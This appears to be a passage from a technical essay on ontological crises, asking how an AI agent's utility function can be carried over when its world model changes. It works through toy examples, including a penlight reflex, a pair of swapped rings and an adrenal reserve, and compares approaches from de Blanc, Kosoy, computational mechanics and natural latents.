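Each of the four new states can map to *well* or *ill*, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible mappings. All 16 fit the predictions about waiting, including the one that maps every state to *well*. Only one fits the predictions about the penlight, and it maps both reflex states to *well* and the other two to *ill*. If the old utility function gave 1 to *well* and 0 to *ill*, the new one gives 1 to patients with the reflex and 0 to patients without it, whether or not they have F.

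De Blanc's total gives the same answer. Without the penlight, six of the 16 assignments tie for the lowest error, 4 bits, because every even split of the four states has the same error. One of the six is the correct assignment and another is exactly backwards, so an agent that started from a random map could end up trying to make its patients ill.

To fit the penlight example to his format, where observations depend only on the current state, we split *well* into two states, one with the pupil at rest and one with it shrunk, and keep *ill* as one. The new model then has six states instead of four. The lowest possible total is 12 bits, and only the map that ignores F achieves it. Each of the six states adds one bit for each of the two actions, because translating into the old model and back loses the value of F, which leaves two equally likely possibilities.

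### What the old utility left open

Whether the agent has lost anything depends on what F is. If F is a vital essence that affects nothing, the translation has removed an empty distinction, as Peirce intended his maxim to do. But F might be a weak spot in an artery that a scanner would show but this agent cannot detect. It might also be undetectable agony, in which case anyone who meant "well" to exclude agony has lost something important. The matrices are the same in all three cases, so de Blanc's procedure treats them identically.

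If "could" covers every conceivable test, the weak artery affects what the new states mean even before anyone builds a scanner. But this doesn't determine how the agent should score a weak artery.

Suppose the hospital now buys a scanner. De Blanc assumes that both models have the same actions, so someone must first decide what the old model would have predicted about scans. If it would have predicted a weak spot in a tenth of patients, whether well or ill, the scan predictions fit equally badly whichever old state each new state is mapped to, so the map stays the same. If it would have predicted a clear scan for everyone who was well, a patient with the reflex and a weak artery matches neither old state, because the penlight result fits *well* and the scan result fits *ill*. Likewise, the patient with no cortisol reserve matched "healthy" if the agent waited and "ill" if a surgeon operated.

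The old scores don't settle such cases. Suppose that a tenth of the patients with the reflex have the weak artery, and that the programmers meant the score of 1 for *well* as an average over everything the old model left out. Let a be the score for the reflex with a weak artery, and b the score for the reflex without one. All we know is that

0.1a + 0.9b = 1

De Blanc's map sets both scores to 1, so an agent that follows it has no reason to repair the artery, even after the scan. But a = 0 and b ≈ 1.11 also satisfy the equation, and they would give the agent a strong reason to repair it. At the end of his paper, De Blanc suggests instead giving the agent a single model with utilities for only some of its states and having it generalize to the rest. This approach at least makes explicit that the remaining scores are missing.

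### Rings that trade places

The penlight worked because *well* and *ill* respond to it differently. Sometimes two old states respond identically to everything the agent can do. Suppose a robot looks after Clara's two rings and wants her to wear the one from her wedding. Its old model has two states, *Original* on her finger and *Duplicate* on her finger. The robot can look at her hand, which looks the same in both states, or swap the rings, which switches the state. It then replaces this model with one learned from experience, whose two states are identified only by numbers.

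Matching state 1 with either *Original* or *Duplicate* reproduces every prediction perfectly. De Blanc's total is zero for both maps and 8 bits for the map halfway between them, so his program would settle on one or the other depending on where it started. If it settles on the wrong one, the robot will replace the wedding ring on Clara's finger with the duplicate.

A *symmetry* of a model is a way of exchanging its states that leaves the effects of every action and all observations unchanged. If φ matches the new model to the old one perfectly and σ is a symmetry of the old one, then φ followed by σ is also a perfect match. De Blanc requires that the map depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled, so a rule that meets this requirement gives no basis for choosing between the two maps. This time the robot can act on the difference by exchanging the rings,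 but it can't learn which ring is which through any action.

Adding or removing F is also a symmetry, but it caused no trouble because the old utility function never depended on F. The rings cause trouble because the robot scores the two states differently. If its utility depended only on keeping both rings in the house, which is what Clara paid $300 for, either map would work.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) deals with people who judge an AI system's behaviour using concepts that differ from those in the system's model. It defines a translation as a linear function that computes the old features of each possible behaviour from its new ones. In the penlight example, "well" is the sum of the two reflex states. The paper also gives the example of a person who judges by features that don't change under a certain symmetry. In that case, it is enough to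 consider reward functions that don't change under it either. This restriction would suit the goal of keeping both rings, but not the goal of wearing the original.

The robot needs some record that both models share. If the robot knows that Clara was wearing the original when it started work, and the world was then in state 2 according to the new model, then state 2 is *Original*. De Blanc's total contains no term for the starting state. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) does account for it, by requiring that a world model simplified by merging states preserve the starting probabilities as well as the effects of actions. If the robot was unsure from the beginning which ring was which, the starting state doesn't help either.

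### States made of predictions

If both models described their states by what those states predict, there might be nothing to translate. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield build such states for a process that an observer watches but does not control. They put two pasts in the same *causal state* exactly when both give the same probabilities for every possible future. They prove that causal states predict the future as well as the entire past does, and that no equally predictive states need less memory. Any equally predictive states that need the same amount of memory are the causal states under other names, except for pasts with zero probability.

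These causal states omit everything a passive observer can't use. An agent that only waits sees nothing from any patient, so all its pasts belong to a single causal state, which doesn't distinguish *well* from *ill*.

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extend the idea to a system that receives inputs, which for an agent are its actions, and call the resulting model the *ε-transducer*. A past now includes both inputs and outputs. Two pasts are equivalent when they give the same probabilities for future outputs, given any future inputs. Without conditioning on future inputs, the states would depend on how often somebody used the penlight, which is a fact about the hospital's routine, not the patient.

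Suppose the agent meets a new patient. The ε-transducer has three states: untested, pupil shrunk, and pupil not shrunk. F doesn't appear in it. These states describe the agent's evidence, whereas *well* and *ill* describe the patient's condition. But we can also merge conditions, treating two as the same if every action gives the same observations in both and leads to equivalent conditions. Computer scientists call this *bisimulation*, and de Blanc's criterion is a tolerant version of it. Merging the four new states this way leaves two, which correspond exactly to *well* and *ill*.

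Rosas and colleagues prove that this kind of merging turns any model whose states contain only information from the past into the ε-transducer. They want to build computationally efficient simulated worlds for testing AI systems, and a simulation can leave out whatever the system could never detect. An agent that cared about F would behave the same way in such a simulation as in a full one, although the simulation contains no F for it to protect. They also show that models with hidden conditions can sometimes be made smaller only by allowing negative "probabilities". Those models still predict correctly, but it is hard to say what their states represent, and therefore what an agent that valued one of those states would want.

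The two-state and four-state models predict the same result for every sequence of waiting and testing, so they reduce to the same model and the old utility carries over. But in most ontological crises, the agent changes models because the old predictions were wrong, and a new state such as *No reserve* may have no counterpart in the old model.

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy (2019) tries to avoid translation by defining rewards on *instrumental states*, which consist entirely of predictions about what would follow from any course of action. Such a reward function applies to every model, because every model makes predictions. The agent need not observe the reward when it earns it, just as someone who donates to malaria prevention may never see the person the money saves. But two states that no experiment could distinguish must have the same reward. Otherwise,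 Kosoy argues, the agent could face two hypotheses that call for opposite actions and have no way of learning which is true.

She also requires the reward for a mixture of states to be the corresponding average of their rewards. With this condition, we can work out exactly how much freedom is left in the case of the adrenal glands. Let w be the chance of steady readings if the agent waits, and o the chance if a surgeon operates, and consider only one step. Every possible state is then a point in a square. *Sound* is at (1, 1), *Shock* is at (0, 0), and *No reserve* is at (1, 0). If *Sound* has a reward of 1 and *Shock* a reward of 0, the reward function must have the form

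R(w, o) = v·w + (1 − v)·o

where v is the reward for *No reserve*. If "healthy" meant only having steady numbers, v is 1. If it meant only being able to withstand an operation, v is 0. The old scores for healthy and ill patients are consistent with both. Defining the reward on predictions gives *No reserve* a definite place, but somebody still has to choose v.

Kosoy proves that for every reward function of this kind, some experiment gives an estimate that is correct on average for the state in which the experiment began. The agent doesn't have to keep running the experiment. In her example, an agent wants paperclips inside a closed box, but opening the shutter to look at them deforms them, so the agent mostly has to leave them unseen, like Peirce's diamond in its cushion.

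Death is a problem for this approach, as *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* acknowledges. If an agent always observes the same thing after it dies and can no longer affect anything, all the worlds that might follow its death count as a single instrumental state, with a single reward. The father who wants his savings to support his daughter after his death could have no reason to prefer a fund that will last to one that will fail. Kosoy considers letting such agents value differences they can't observe, but they would lose the guarantee of being able to learn what serves their goals.

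### Merging by reward

Many methods for simplifying models merge two states only if they have the same reward as well as the same behaviour. Rosas and colleagues allow for this by letting the "outcome" that an agent receives include a reward signal. As with value equivalence, this works only if we already know the rewards, and in an ontological crisis the rewards of the new states are what we are trying to find.

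Suppose we guess the rewards for the four new states, using only 0 and 1. There are 16 possible reward functions. States with and without the reflex never merge, because the penlight separates them. Two states that differ only in F merge if we guess the same reward for both. So 4 of the guesses leave two states, 8 leave three and 4 leave all four.

The merged model keeps F if we guess that F matters and drops it if we guess that it doesn't. The model is tidy either way, but neither result is evidence about what the agent valued before. If the agent receives real rewards in the new states, it can learn from them, but then its goal is again whatever arrives in the reward channel.

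### Concepts that two models must share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept is sure to survive a change of model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree about the joint probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice wants to know when her hidden variable Λ will be a function of Bob's, whatever his is, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers. The two conditions are:

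- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ, so Λ explains all of the connection between them.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas nearly meets both. We can measure it from any small part of the gas, and once we know it, learning the details of one part gives us almost no information about another part some distance away.

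They require Bob's variable, like Alice's, to mediate between the two observations, and prove that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her variable is a natural latent. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could choose either observation as his hidden variable. X₁ trivially explains its own connection with X₂, so if he chose X₁, Alice's variable would have to be a function of X₁. He could equally well choose X₂, so her variable has to be a function of X₂ too. Redundancy is also sufficient, because any information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's variable.

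If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. Wentworth and Lorell describe somebody who flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The second batch is nearly always enough to tell the majority in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

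Bob can also make observations that Alice knows nothing about. This is an advantage over de Blanc's procedure, which compares two entire models. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are the results of shining the penlight into the left eye and then the right, and that both pupils always react alike. Having the reflex is a natural latent, since either eye reveals it and it fully explains why they agree. A new model that correctly predicts both results and explains their connection has to include the reflex in some form, even if it also predicts the results of scans. It does not have to include F, because neither eye reveals it.

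An agent that only waited would see nothing at either time, and the only natural latent over two constants is a constant. So actions matter here too, though they don't appear in the theorem. The theorem starts from the joint distribution of some observations, and which observations there are depends on what someone does.

| Construction | What it describes | Waiting only | With the penlight |
|---|---|---|---|
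| Causal states | pasts of a process nobody controls | one state | depends on when somebody uses it |
| ε-transducer | pasts of actions and observations together | one state | three states |
| Natural latents | a joint distribution of observations | a constant | the reflex |

Natural latents also share the limits of passive data. *Sensor*, *Lamp* and *Damp*, the three explanations of the green lights on the ward, give health and the light the same joint distribution, so any natural latent of these two observations is the same under all three. The two observations have no exact natural latent. If *Damp* is true, the damp explains the whole connection between the light and the patient's health, but it does not qualify because the light leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, out of a possible 1 bit, about whether a room is damp.

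A concept can even pass the test perfectly and still split into two concepts later. Suppose the monitor on a well-run ward always shows correctly whether a patient is healthy, and the nurse copies the reading onto a chart. Let X₁ be the reading and X₂ the chart entry. "What the monitor shows" is then a natural latent, and so is "whether the patient is healthy", because the two always coincide on this ward. Wentworth and Lorell prove that two natural latents over the same observations determine each other, so it makes no difference which one the agent values.

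Then someone plays last week's recording on the monitor. The theorem is still true, but the old joint distribution no longer describes the ward, and the two concepts no longer match. We could apply the theorem again to the distribution that results from each action, but the translation might differ from one action to the next. The theorem also gives an agent that learned its goal on the well-run ward no reason to keep one concept rather than the other.
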